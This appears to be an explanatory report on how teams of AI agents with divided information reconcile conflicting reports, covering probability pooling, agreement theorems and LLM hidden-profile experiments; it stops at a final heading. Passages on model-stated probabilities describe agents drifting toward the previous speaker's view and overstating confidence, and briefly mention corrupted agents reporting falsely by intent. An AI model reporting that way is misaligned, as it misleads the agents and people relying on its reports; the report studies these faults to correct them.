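# Reconciling conflicting reports about the world among AI agents with different information

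## Why AI agents hold conflicting beliefs, and the terms needed to compare them

AI agents that work together on a task often send each other incompatible reports about the same fact. For example, one agent reports that a server has failed while another reports that it is only busy, or two agents find different revenue figures for the same company. Reconciling these reports means using everything the agents have observed to work out what is most probably true now and how confident to be in it. The *state* is the present fact in dispute. A *report* is whatever one agent tells another about the state, whether a bare answer, a probability or a piece of evidence. The methods for reconciling reports come from philosophers' work on testimony (when to believe another's word), the mathematics of combining probabilities, and experiments on language models.

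A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a file reader, a web search or a camera feed, and returning the result of each tool call so that it can choose its next step. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the AI company Anthropic's definition of agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents more broadly, as any system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy. In a common kind of team, a lead agent gives parts of a job to worker agents and combines their results.

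### Why the information stays divided

A model can consider only what is in its context window, the limited stretch of text it processes at one time. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature that runs several coding agents together, each teammate works in its own context window and communicates by message. If one teammate opens a file, the others learn what it contains only if they open it too or receive a message about it. *Private information* is information that only one agent has, and *shared information* is information that all of them have.

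Much of the division of information among agents follows from the work itself. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of robots with different sensors and of coding agents that inspect different files because the whole repository is too large for any one of them. Designers also divide information on purpose. The companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), puts "least privilege" first among its ten principles for managing risk. An agent under that rule can access only what its own task requires, so it may be unable to check another agent's claim. In Claude Code, for example, a developer can restrict a teammate agent to a fixed list of tools.

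Agents also observe the world at different times. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on agents that share files and other changeable data, that a tool call finishes in milliseconds while a model's reasoning takes seconds or minutes. Other agents can change the shared files several times while one agent is still reasoning about what it read.

Shi and colleagues list obstacles to resolving conflicts by sending everything to a single agent: bandwidth, memory, context length, and observations in forms that another agent cannot interpret, such as raw sensor data sent to a model that reads text. Even when everything fits, the receiving model may use it badly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Overall scores fell by 24.3% on average when the longest inputs tested grew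 from 128,000 tokens to a million. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, 8.5%, and the largest was 60.5%. Part of the average drop reflects small context windows, because the test cut the middle out of any input too long for a model.

By contrast, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found no clear loss of accuracy from a longer prompt. When a puzzle prompt was padded from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 44.2% to 42.0%, a drop within the noise. But the padding consisted of other puzzles without their solutions, and the model didn't need to find anything in it. In ATLAS, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for retrieving particular items fell from 85 to 50 over the longer range. Length alone may therefore do little harm, while picking scattered facts out of a long input gets harder, and merging conflicting reports mostly requires picking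 out such facts.

Dividing the reading among agents can help them find contradictions but make them less likely to report them. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) planted 73 numerical contradictions in the documents of 11 legal review tasks and gave three models similar budgets. A single agent found both halves of a contradiction 50.2% of the time, while the workers in a team whose lead had to delegate all the reading found both 68.7% of the time. However, the single agent flagged 16.2% of the contradictions in its final report and the team only 13.2%, because workers left figures out of their summaries. When one worker had read both figures, the team flagged 34.2% of the contradictions, compared with 22.5% for the single agent on the same cases. When the figures were split between workers, the team flagged 10.0% and the single agent 18.9%. Most of these conflicts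 never reached the reconciliation stage because no agent compared the two figures.

### Sorting conflicts by cause

The right response to a conflict depends on its cause. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) argues this for models that answer from web searches. Experts sorted the results of 458 queries by whether and why the pages disagreed, and each category had its own appropriate response, such as preferring the newer page or presenting both sides of a controversy. Telling a model the correct category raised the share of appropriate responses by about 24 percentage points. Teams of agents need slightly different categories, because agents also repeat one another.

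Agents may disagree because they have *different evidence*. In one task from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026), a group has to choose an evacuation route. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream will release water within a minute. An agent with only the first fact can reasonably think the bridge is usable. Neither agent has made a mistake, and the remedy is to combine the two facts.

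Agents can also disagree because they looked at different times. In an example from Yang and colleagues, agent A reads a file and starts to write code that uses a function named there. While A is thinking, agent B renames the function. A's belief was true when A formed it but is now false, which makes it a *stale report*. The remedy is to timestamp every report and look again before acting. A source's track record is a poor guide to this kind of error. *Truth Discovery to Resolve Object Conflicts in Linked Data* (2015) compared four methods of choosing between conflicting database entries and found them least accurate on out-of-date values. It concluded that methods based only on source reliability need extra information to handle such values.

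*Copied reports* make a belief look better supported than it is. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, collected flight data from 38 websites in 2011 and found five groups of sites with shared or copied data. Taking the most common value for each item gave the right answer 86.4% of the time. When the researchers kept only one site from each group, so that each original source counted once, the figure rose to 92.7%.

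Two agents may have the same observation and draw *different readings* from it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web service that repeatedly times out. The service may be broken, or it may be temporarily refusing requests because it has received too many. Sharing the error log will not settle which reading is right. The agents need an observation on which the two readings differ, so they should keep both possibilities in mind and try the service again later. An agent that records only "broken" will avoid the service and never collect the evidence that could correct its belief.

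Comparing the agents' reasoning can help locate a disagreement of this sort. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose that agents who reason differently and decide differently should look for more context. They propose that a human take over when agents reason alike but decide differently, because those agents probably weigh values differently. Their test used 600 social-media items that people had already rated for hate speech. Human raters disagreed much more where the agents' decisions diverged. Among those items, however, they disagreed only slightly more when the agents reasoned alike than when they reasoned differently (0.78 against 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the test gives little support to treating the two situations differently. The idea also suits questions of value better than questions of fact, such as whether a service is running.

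A *corrupted agent* is one whose reports are false through fault, tampering or intent. One of the flight websites often gave wrong scheduled arrival times, and excluding it reduced the average number of different values for that item from 1.65 to 1.31. The remedy for corruption is to discount or exclude the source, but doing this for other kinds of conflict can discard useful reports. One stock-price site in the same study had an accuracy of 6% because it had stopped refreshing its data the month before. It could be mistaken for a corrupted source, though its prices may have been correct for that earlier date.

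Finally, the agents may be answering *different questions*. Some flight sites gave the takeoff time as the "departure" while most gave the time the plane left the gate, so both could be right. Software teams have the same problem when one agent describes the live system and another describes the test copy. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) files each claim under the thing described, the property, the version of the code and the environment it runs in. It treats two claims as competing only if all four match, and otherwise keeps both.

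No single cause of conflict is common enough to assume by default. Li, Dong and colleagues examined by hand 25 conflicting items in each of two fields, stock prices and flights. For stock prices, 46% of the inconsistency came from differences in meaning, 34% from old data and 11% from apparent mistakes. For flights, 33% came from differences in meaning, 11% from old data and 56% from apparent mistakes. The samples are small, but the mix of causes clearly varies by field.

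A designer also cannot rely on a model to work out the cause from the text. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 fast classification models on the search results from Cattan and colleagues. These classifiers picked the right category for 50% to 67% of queries, and the best general language model in the comparison reached 70%. Publication dates had no measurable influence on the classifiers' answers, although dates are the most direct clue that a page is stale. Recording when and where each report came from is safer than relying on a model to infer it later. Zhou and colleagues provide some support for this approach. Their system records evidence, times and the status of each claim, and applies different rules to different kinds of conflict. It correctly answered 97% of a set of questions with contradictory sources, compared with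 61% for the best method that combined finished answers, but the test had only 75 questions and used one model.

### Probability terms and the loading door

Suppose three agents need to know whether a warehouse's loading door is open or closed. We will use this example from here on.

- Agent A has a camera that is right 80% of the time. A read it just now and reports that the door is open.
- Agent B has a sensor that is right 90% of the time. B read it ten minutes ago and reports that the door is closed.
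- Agent C reports that the door is closed, but C has only read B's note.

Before any report comes in, the chance that the door is open is 50%. This is the *prior*, the probability of a claim before taking some piece of evidence into account. The probability afterwards is the *posterior*. How far the evidence moves one to the other depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that "right 80% of the time" holds whichever way the door stands. The camera then shows "open" 80% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed, so A's report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favour of open. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

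posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With a prior of 50%, the odds that the door is open start at 1 to 1. A's report alone would take them to 4 to 1, a posterior of 80%. The posterior depends on the prior as well as on the camera. If the door stood open only a fifth of the time, the odds would start at 1 to 4, and the same report would bring them to 1 to 1, or 50%. By the same reasoning, B's sensor had a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of closed when B read it.

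*Log-odds* turn this multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), which with natural logarithms gives 0 for 50%, about 1.39 for 80% and about 2.20 for 90%. If a second camera, as accurate as A's and with errors unrelated to A's, also shows "open", the two reports add 1.39 each, for a total of 2.77, or a probability of about 94%. The addition is valid only for independent evidence, meaning that once the true state of the door is known, one report does not help predict the other.

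These calculations need trustworthy probabilities. An agent is *calibrated* if, at every level of confidence, its claims come true about as often as it says they will, so about 70% of the claims it makes at 70% confidence are true. Suppose an agent's claims at 90% confidence are true only 70% of the time. A listener who starts from even odds and believes the agent will use odds of 9 to 1, when its record supports only about 2.3 to 1. A calibrated agent can still be uninformative. If a door is open half the time, an agent that always reports a 50% chance that it is open is perfectly calibrated, but its reports never help a listener tell when the door is open.

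Researchers judge how well a team has combined its reports by comparing it with the *full-information benchmark*, which is how well a single reasoner does when given all the agents' evidence. Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models on 65 tasks and found that groups with divided information chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Because they designed the tasks so that the facts everyone shared pointed to a wrong answer, the gap may well be smaller in everyday work. In the door example, the single reasoner would have the camera's reading, the sensor's reading with its time, and the knowledge that C never looked.

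A majority vote uses none of this information and comes out two to one for closed. It gives C's repetition the same weight as a direct observation of the door, and it does not account for the age of B's reading or the difference in accuracy between the camera and the sensor. Whether the door is open is not yet settled, and the steps that follow will change the answer.

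## What agents should send each other: answers, probabilities or evidence

An agent can report a belief as an answer, a probability or evidence. Agent A could send "the door is open", "the door is 80% likely to be open" or "my camera, which is right 80% of the time, showed the door open just now". An answer leaves out how sure the sender is and why, which is partly why a majority vote about the loading door goes wrong. Whether an agent can safely send less than its evidence depends on how its observations combine with those of the other agents.

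### How exchanging probabilities leads to agreement

In ideal conditions, two agents can end a disagreement by exchanging only probabilities. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if they are based on quite different information. *Common knowledge* means that both people know a fact, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their posteriors and trust each other meet this condition.

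The proof starts with the set of situations that the agents commonly know they might be in. The first agent's possible observations divide this set into smaller groups. If it is common knowledge that the first agent's posterior is 30%, then that posterior must be 30% in every group, so the event's probability given the whole set is also 30%. The same argument applies to the second agent. Both posteriors therefore equal the event's probability given the same set, calculated from the same prior, so they must be equal.

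The common prior matters in practice because a listener needs it to work out what the speaker saw. In the door example, if agent A starts with a 20% probability that the door is open, a camera reading of "open" raises that only to 50%. A listener who assumes that A started from 50% will conclude that A saw nothing useful. Designers can avoid this by giving every agent the same base rate, or by having agents report likelihood ratios instead of posteriors.

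Common knowledge also requires more than each agent knowing the other's posterior. In a card version of Aumann's example, one card is drawn at random from four numbered 1 to 4, and two agents estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. The first agent sees only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and the second sees only whether it is the 4. If the card is a 1, the first agent's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's posterior, yet they still disagree. The posteriors aren't common knowledge because the second agent can't rule out card 3, and with card 3 the first agent wouldn't know whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

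The agents can remove the difference by taking turns announcing their current posteriors, a procedure described by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. In the card example, the first agent announces 1/2, which reveals nothing because it would announce 1/2 for any card. The second announces 1/3, which rules out card 4. If the card were a 3, the first agent would now know it and drop to 0. Instead it repeats 1/2, so the second agent learns that the card is a 1 or a 2 and also moves to 1/2. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two agents with a common prior and finitely many possible observations always reach agreement this way.

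Two agents who exchange posteriors may take a long time to agree, with no visible progress on the way. For any number n, they can repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n−1 steps before agreeing. They can also announce matching numbers before the process has finished. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example in which two perfectly rational agents take turns announcing 1/4, twice each, and then both move to 3/4. A system that stops as soon as two agents announce the same number would stop at 1/4.

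Later work put limits on how long approximate agreement can take. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that the amount of communication needed depends on how close the agents want to get and how reliably, but not on how much each knows. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proved a matching bound for agents who are not perfectly rational but satisfy a kind of calibration. They need at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds to come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases. For a gap of 0.1 in 90% of cases, this worst-case bound is 1,000 rounds, far more than a designer would pay to run with language models. If agents exchange only the actions they recommend, they agree within 1/(εδ) rounds, meaning that each considers the other's recommendation nearly as good as its own.

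### Why agents can agree without using all their evidence

Agents can agree on a probability without having pooled their evidence. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which two agents each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether the numbers match. Each agent assigns a probability of 1/6 to a match, whatever it rolled, so they agree from the start and exchanging probabilities changes nothing. But if one agent announces that it rolled a six, the other knows whether the numbers match.

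Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. For a randomly chosen prior, a single exchange leads with probability 1 to the same posterior as sharing all the information, because an exact probability almost always identifies what the speaker saw. The review illustrates this with slightly loaded dice whose faces come up between 16.4% and 17.0% of the time, each with a different frequency. An agent that rolls a six now reports a 17.0% chance of a match, from which the other agent can infer the roll. But this works only if agents calculate and report their probabilities exactly. An agent that rounds to the nearest 5% would report 15% for every face. Agents in engineered systems also often check whether two things match, such as part numbers, software versions or file formats.

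*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) identifies a condition under which agreement can be trusted. Two pieces of evidence are *substitutes* if learning one is worth less to someone who already has the other, as is usually the case with a second camera pointed at the loading door. They are *complements* if learning one is worth more to someone who already has the other, as with the dice. The paper's example of complements is two random bits and the question of whether they differ. Learning one bit does not reduce the expected squared error of a forecast if the other is unknown, but reduces it by 1/4 if the other is known. The paper proves that if the agents' pieces of evidence are substitutes, and remain so after any partial exchange, then agents who nearly agree also have beliefs close to those they would hold after sharing everything.

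*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) has a similar result for predictors trained on data. It requires that whenever a predictor using both agents' data beats a constant guess, some predictor using only one agent's data also beats a constant guess. Under this condition, predictions that neither agent's data alone could improve are close to the best joint prediction. The condition fails when the task is to tell whether two items match and each agent sees only one of them, because comparing both items always gives the right answer but seeing one is no better than guessing.

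A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In an example of Aumann's, two agents estimate the chance that the next toss of a coin will land heads. They don't know the coin's bias and initially consider every bias equally likely. An agent could reach an estimate of 2/3 after seeing one toss that landed heads, or after seeing three heads and a tail. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the speaker saw cannot tell how much weight to give the estimate.

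A probability also doesn't show whether two agents saw the same thing. In another example from the review, a coin favours either heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice, and each of two agents sees one flip chosen at random. Both see heads, so both put the chance of a heads-favouring coin at 90%. After exchanging these figures, they both move to about 94%. If they had also said which flip they saw, they would have stayed at 90% if they saw the same flip, or reached about 99% if they saw different ones. In the warehouse, agent C's "10% likely to be open" looks like a second sensor's report, although C has only read B's note.

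### Measuring what a probability leaves out

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, measured this loss and tested it on language models. In their central example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If the order and the delivery are independent and each type is equally likely, each agent honestly reports a 50% chance that they match, whatever it has seen. No formula for combining these reports can show whether the delivery matches the order, because the reports are the same in every case. The agents can find out by sharing the connector types instead.

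Their measure uses log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Certainty in the truth costs 0, and a forecast of 50% costs log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The *reporting loss* is

Δ = R(probabilities) − R(evidence)

where R(probabilities) is the lowest expected penalty possible for someone who sees every agent's exact probability, and R(evidence) is the lowest possible for someone who sees all their evidence. In both cases the forecaster also has the shared information. A loss of zero means that probabilities are as good as the evidence itself. For the connectors the loss is 0.69, the largest possible for an even question. Because the definition assumes that every agent reports perfectly, it measures the limits of the message format and not the mistakes of the model.

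When the agents' observations were independent, sending probabilities instead of the observations themselves lost nothing. Chu and Shen gave three agents each a private sensor that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the result of a shared inspection. A formula that counts the shared inspection only once recovered the correct joint probability in all 32 combinations of readings, for both sizes of Qwen model tested. Sending the three readings still took fewer tokens than sending the probabilities (24 compared with 33.6), and needed one model call instead of four.

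The results differed when the agents had to compare specifications. An order and a product each had a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating. The product had to have the same connector type as the order and meet its capacity and temperature requirements. Combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a model gave it in all 60. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so an agent that always answered "incompatible" would do about as well as the combined probabilities. Both Qwen models had reported their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

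Chu and Shen also varied the reporting loss across nine versions of another task. In all nine, the larger Qwen model's extra penalty from combining probabilities instead of reading the facts was within 0.020 of the calculated loss. The smaller model's penalty was further from the calculated loss because it misjudged some probabilities and misread some facts. A designer who knows how a task's evidence fits together can therefore estimate the loss before building anything, but these artificial tasks had known probabilities, which real tasks seldom have.

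### Asking before sending

Sending all the evidence can be wasteful when only a small part of it matters and the sender doesn't know which part. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a maintenance manual that lists, for each of 16 or 64 error codes, whether the machine needs service. Another agent knows which code has appeared. If only the agent with the manual can send messages, it has to send roughly one bit per entry to cover every possible code. If the other agent first sends the code, then with 64 entries the two agents need only six bits for the code and one for the reply.

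With a limit of 64 tokens per case, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases. Sending as many entries as would fit gave the right answer in only 74, because about seven entries fitted and the model had to guess when the one it needed was missing. When both agents knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100, so the advantage came from telling the sender what to look for.

A shorter encoding also removed the advantage. When software packed the whole table into hexadecimal digits, each standing for four entries, the table fit within the limit and the model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. But with a table of 1,024 entries and a limit of 256 tokens, the larger Qwen model received the whole table and still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly, compared with 25 of 25 when the agents asked first. With its reasoning allowance raised from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it answered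 all 25 correctly.

Asking first can fail because the question never arrives. Gemma, a smaller model from another family, left the error code out of 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, compared with 37 for simple one-way sending. The final reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry. The smaller Qwen model rarely omitted the code, but its reader was usually certain of its answer even when the code was missing. A simple software check that the question is present would catch these omissions.

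Asking also takes more computation. For the larger Qwen model on the smaller tables, asking cut the delivered text from 61 tokens to 28, but it needed three model calls instead of one and raised total processing from about 4,700 tokens to 12,200. Asking first is most useful where communication is limited or the receiver handles long inputs poorly.

### What agents lose by sending only answers

The connector example shows the limits of probabilities, but answers can lose still more. Shi and colleagues proved this with a task they call *chained parity*. In its three-bit version, each bit is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One agent, Alice, sees the first and third bits, and another, Bob, sees the second. The probability that the correct answer is "yes" is

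p = 0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. The full formula gives 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so "no" is the better answer. The table shows the agents over three rounds, first exchanging probabilities of "yes" and then exchanging only the answer each thinks more likely.

| Round | Speaker | Probability sent | Answer sent when agents exchange only answers |
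|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Bob | 55% | Yes |
| 3 | Alice | 45% | Yes |

Alice's first estimate uses only the first bit, because the other terms depend on Bob's bit and average out to zero. Bob infers from her 70% that the first bit is +1. Alice infers from his 55% that the second bit is −1, then adds the third term and reaches the correct 45%. When they exchange answers instead, Bob would say "yes" for either value of his bit, so Alice learns nothing and repeats her answer.

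Shi and colleagues proved that this holds for chains of any length. If agents exchange probabilities and every combination of bits so far leads to a different probability, each round adds one bit, and the last speaker ends with the full-information answer. If agents exchange answers and the first weight is larger than the second, every message repeats the first bit. With the weights above, the answer they settle on differs from the best one in the quarter of cases where the second bit is −1 and the third is +1. In those cases, their answer is right 45% of the time, compared with 55% for the best answer.

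This proof is consistent with Chu and Shen's result because Alice's first bit shifts her probability by itself. Her report therefore reveals the bit, and Bob's bit becomes useful once he knows hers. With the connectors, neither agent's observation shifts its own probability, so the first message gives the other agent nothing to update on.

### Correcting the probabilities that models state

These proofs assume that agents report exactly what they ought to believe. Language models can be overconfident, and they can let their reports drift toward whatever the previous speaker said. Shi and colleagues describe both errors with one formula:

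report = 0.5 + c(p − 0.5) + λ(q − 0.5)

Here p is the probability the agent should report and q is the previous agent's report. A value of c above 1 means overconfidence, and a positive λ means the agent leans toward the previous agent's view. Suppose Bob has c = 1 and λ = 1 in the example above. He should report 55%, but he adds Alice's 20-point lean and reports 75%. Alice knows that an accurate report could only be 55% or 85%, so she takes the nearer figure, 85%, and gets Bob's bit wrong.

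Ordinary calibration is not enough to prevent this, because it involves only an agent's own probabilities. Collina and colleagues introduced a stricter requirement, *conversation calibration*. An agent's probabilities must match how often the answer is "yes", even after sorting cases by what the other agent said just before. For example, when Alice says 70% and Bob then says 55%, the answer should be "yes" 55% of the time. The requirement covers only the latest pair of probabilities, not the whole conversation, so a designer can check it with a manageable amount of data. In a larger group, it is enough for the requirement to hold in both directions between one central agent and each of the others, which suits teams with a lead agent and several workers.

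Shi and colleagues use a correction step to bring reports closer to this standard:

1. Collect past cases for which the correct answer is known.
2. Run one round of the conversation on them, recording each agent's raw probability and the corrected probability it received from the previous speaker.
3. Train a small model to predict the correct answer from those two numbers.
4. Send the small model's output in place of the raw probability, and repeat for the next round.

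In the example, such a model would learn that the answer is "yes" 55% of the time when Alice has said 70% and Bob says 75%, so it would send 55%.

The researchers tested this on mazes of 6 by 6 squares. Each of two agents saw half of the squares, and together they had to choose every move along the only correct path. One wrong move ended the attempt. Small models trained for the task solved more mazes over four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. When the researchers added both errors to the probabilities, performance collapsed. Correcting the probabilities using both agents' numbers restored nearly all of the lost performance.

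General-purpose language models benefited much less from exchanging the raw probabilities they stated. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, this worked no better than exchanging moves, and sometimes worse. GPT-4.1-mini improved slightly. Correcting the probabilities at least doubled the average success rate for all four models.

Part of that gain had little to do with communication. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, so the correction could learn to discount up and left. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule. The experiment is good evidence that raw stated probabilities are unreliable, but weaker evidence that corrected ones let agents pool what they know.

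Measuring a model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times and counting its answers helped GPT-4.1-mini but not GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers were often overconfident.

Agents did worst when each received the other's full response, including any reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes this way, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them when it had the whole map. This result counts against sending long, free-form reasoning, but not against sending evidence. Shi and colleagues did not test a message that only copied an agent's half of the 6-by-6 map, which would fit in a few short lines.

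### Choosing what to send

To choose what form of message an agent should send, a designer can imagine a change in that agent's observation. If the change could alter the correct answer without altering the agent's own probability, the agent needs to send the observation itself. Swapping one connector for another is such a change, and similar changes are possible for most questions about whether things match, fit together or exceed a limit set elsewhere.

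A probability is enough when each agent's observation bears on the question by itself, the observations are independent, and the listener knows the prior and any shared evidence behind the report. The designer also needs past cases with known answers to check that the agents' probabilities are calibrated. If the observation is as short as the probability, as with a sensor reading, sending the observation is safer and may take less work. An answer alone is enough only when nobody will need to combine it with other evidence.

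The receiving agent should ask first when the sender has far more information than it can send, or more than the receiver can read reliably, and only the receiver knows which part matters. To do this, the receiver must know what to ask. A separate problem is that agents often fail to volunteer facts nobody has asked for.

For the loading door, probabilities of 80% and 90% would preserve the difference in accuracy between the camera and the sensor, but would leave out the age of B's reading and the source of C's report. In evidence messages, B can add "ten minutes ago" and C can add "according to B's note". Whoever combines the messages can then see that the three reports are based on only two observations of the door.

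## Bringing out facts that only one agent holds

An agent can't ask for a fact that it doesn't know exists, and the agent that has the fact may not realise that the others lack it. Psychologists studied this problem in human groups long before language models. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Some facts about the candidates went to every member and others to only one. All the facts together favoured one candidate, but each member's own set of facts made another look better. The groups tended to choose whoever most members had preferred before the discussion. Researchers call a task like this a *hidden profile*, meaning that the shared facts favour a wrong option and only the pooled private facts reveal the right one.

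Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups talked far more about shared facts than about private ones, and they solved hidden profiles much less often than groups whose members all had complete information. This is partly because more members can mention a shared fact. If each of four members mentions any fact they know with a probability of 30%, a private fact comes up 30% of the time and a shared fact 76% of the time. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, a later experiment, attributes the failures to confirmation bias, because groups tend to keep the option that most members preferred beforehand.

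### The evacuation task

The evacuation task mentioned earlier is a hidden profile for language models. It comes from HiddenBench, the set of 65 tasks by Li, Naito and Shirado. Four agents play village leaders who must choose where to send the villagers.

| Option and route | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City, by a bridge | Hotels are ready with supplies | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute |
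| East Town, by a tunnel | The town offers shelter and volunteers | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire blocks the truck |
| North Hill, by a driveway or walking trails | The school is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide blocks the trails | Nothing |

The shared facts make West City and East Town look comfortable and North Hill look poor. No private fact changes this by itself. The river level matters only to an agent that also knows about the dam, and the fire only to one that knows the truck was heading for the tunnel. Once the agents pool all four private facts, the driveway to North Hill is the only route left. These facts are complements, like the connector types in the previous section, so exchanging probabilities could not replace sharing the facts themselves.

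### How groups of language models perform

Li and colleagues wrote three of the 65 tasks, adapted five from human studies and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, chose correctly at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided among them. The agents did not learn that their facts differed.

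The 15 models tested came from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Results varied widely around the averages given earlier (30.1% for groups after discussion, 80.7% for single agents with all the facts). Gemini-2.5-Pro groups did best, at 67.1%, which was 31 points below the model's score as a single agent with all the facts. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the same gap was 75 points, and GPT-5-Nano groups did not improve with discussion. Neither a model's size nor its skill when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did.

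People had the same difficulty, though less severely. On three of the tasks, members of 24 human groups chose correctly 12.5% of the time before a 15-minute chat and 38.5% afterwards, while people given all the facts did so 60.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 went from 0.8% to 23.3%, and scored 73.3% when given all the facts. It was therefore better than people at using complete information but worse at putting that information together through discussion.

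The gap remains in the newer models that researchers have tested on the same tasks. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi et al., 2026) tested groups of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents with reasoning mode turned off. The groups' majority vote was right 24.6% of the time, while the same model given every fact was right 89.7% of the time. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur et al., 2026), groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents taking turns to speak scored 43.1%, compared with 95.4% with all the facts. Both models come from one developer, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

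### What helps and what doesn't

Longer discussion did not solve the problem. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 10.8% of the time after 5 rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. With so few tasks, the final drop may be due to chance, but accuracy at every length was far below the 73.3% that the model reached when given all the facts.

Discussion generally helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 points in groups of three, 25 points in groups of four and less than one point in groups of seven. The trend is rough, because groups of six gained more than groups of five and each size had its own tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four. Some decline is still expected mathematically. If each member of a group of seven has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know comes up 92% of the time, while a fact known to only one member comes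 up 30% of the time.

Prompts helped somewhat. Asking GPT-4.1 agents to be cooperative left accuracy between 20% and 24%, but telling them that others might have different information raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything they knew raised it to 46.7%.

The effect of dissent depended on the model. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. Gemini-2.5-Flash was already doing well on these three tasks, and the dissenter probably disrupted a discussion that was working. Among people, *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate, a member assigned to oppose the favoured option, made better decisions but had more personal conflict than groups in free discussion. According to the study, the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile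 is stronger. Designers should test a dissenting role with their model before relying on it.

By far the largest gain came from no longer letting agents choose which facts to share. On 18 tasks, Li and colleagues added everything each agent knew to its first message, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Having another agent summarise the discussion after every round raised accuracy only to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, since a summary can't include facts that nobody has stated. Nearly all of the failure on these tasks therefore came from agents not sharing what they knew. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling agents to keep each reply to one or two sentences.

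### When agents have the facts and still fail

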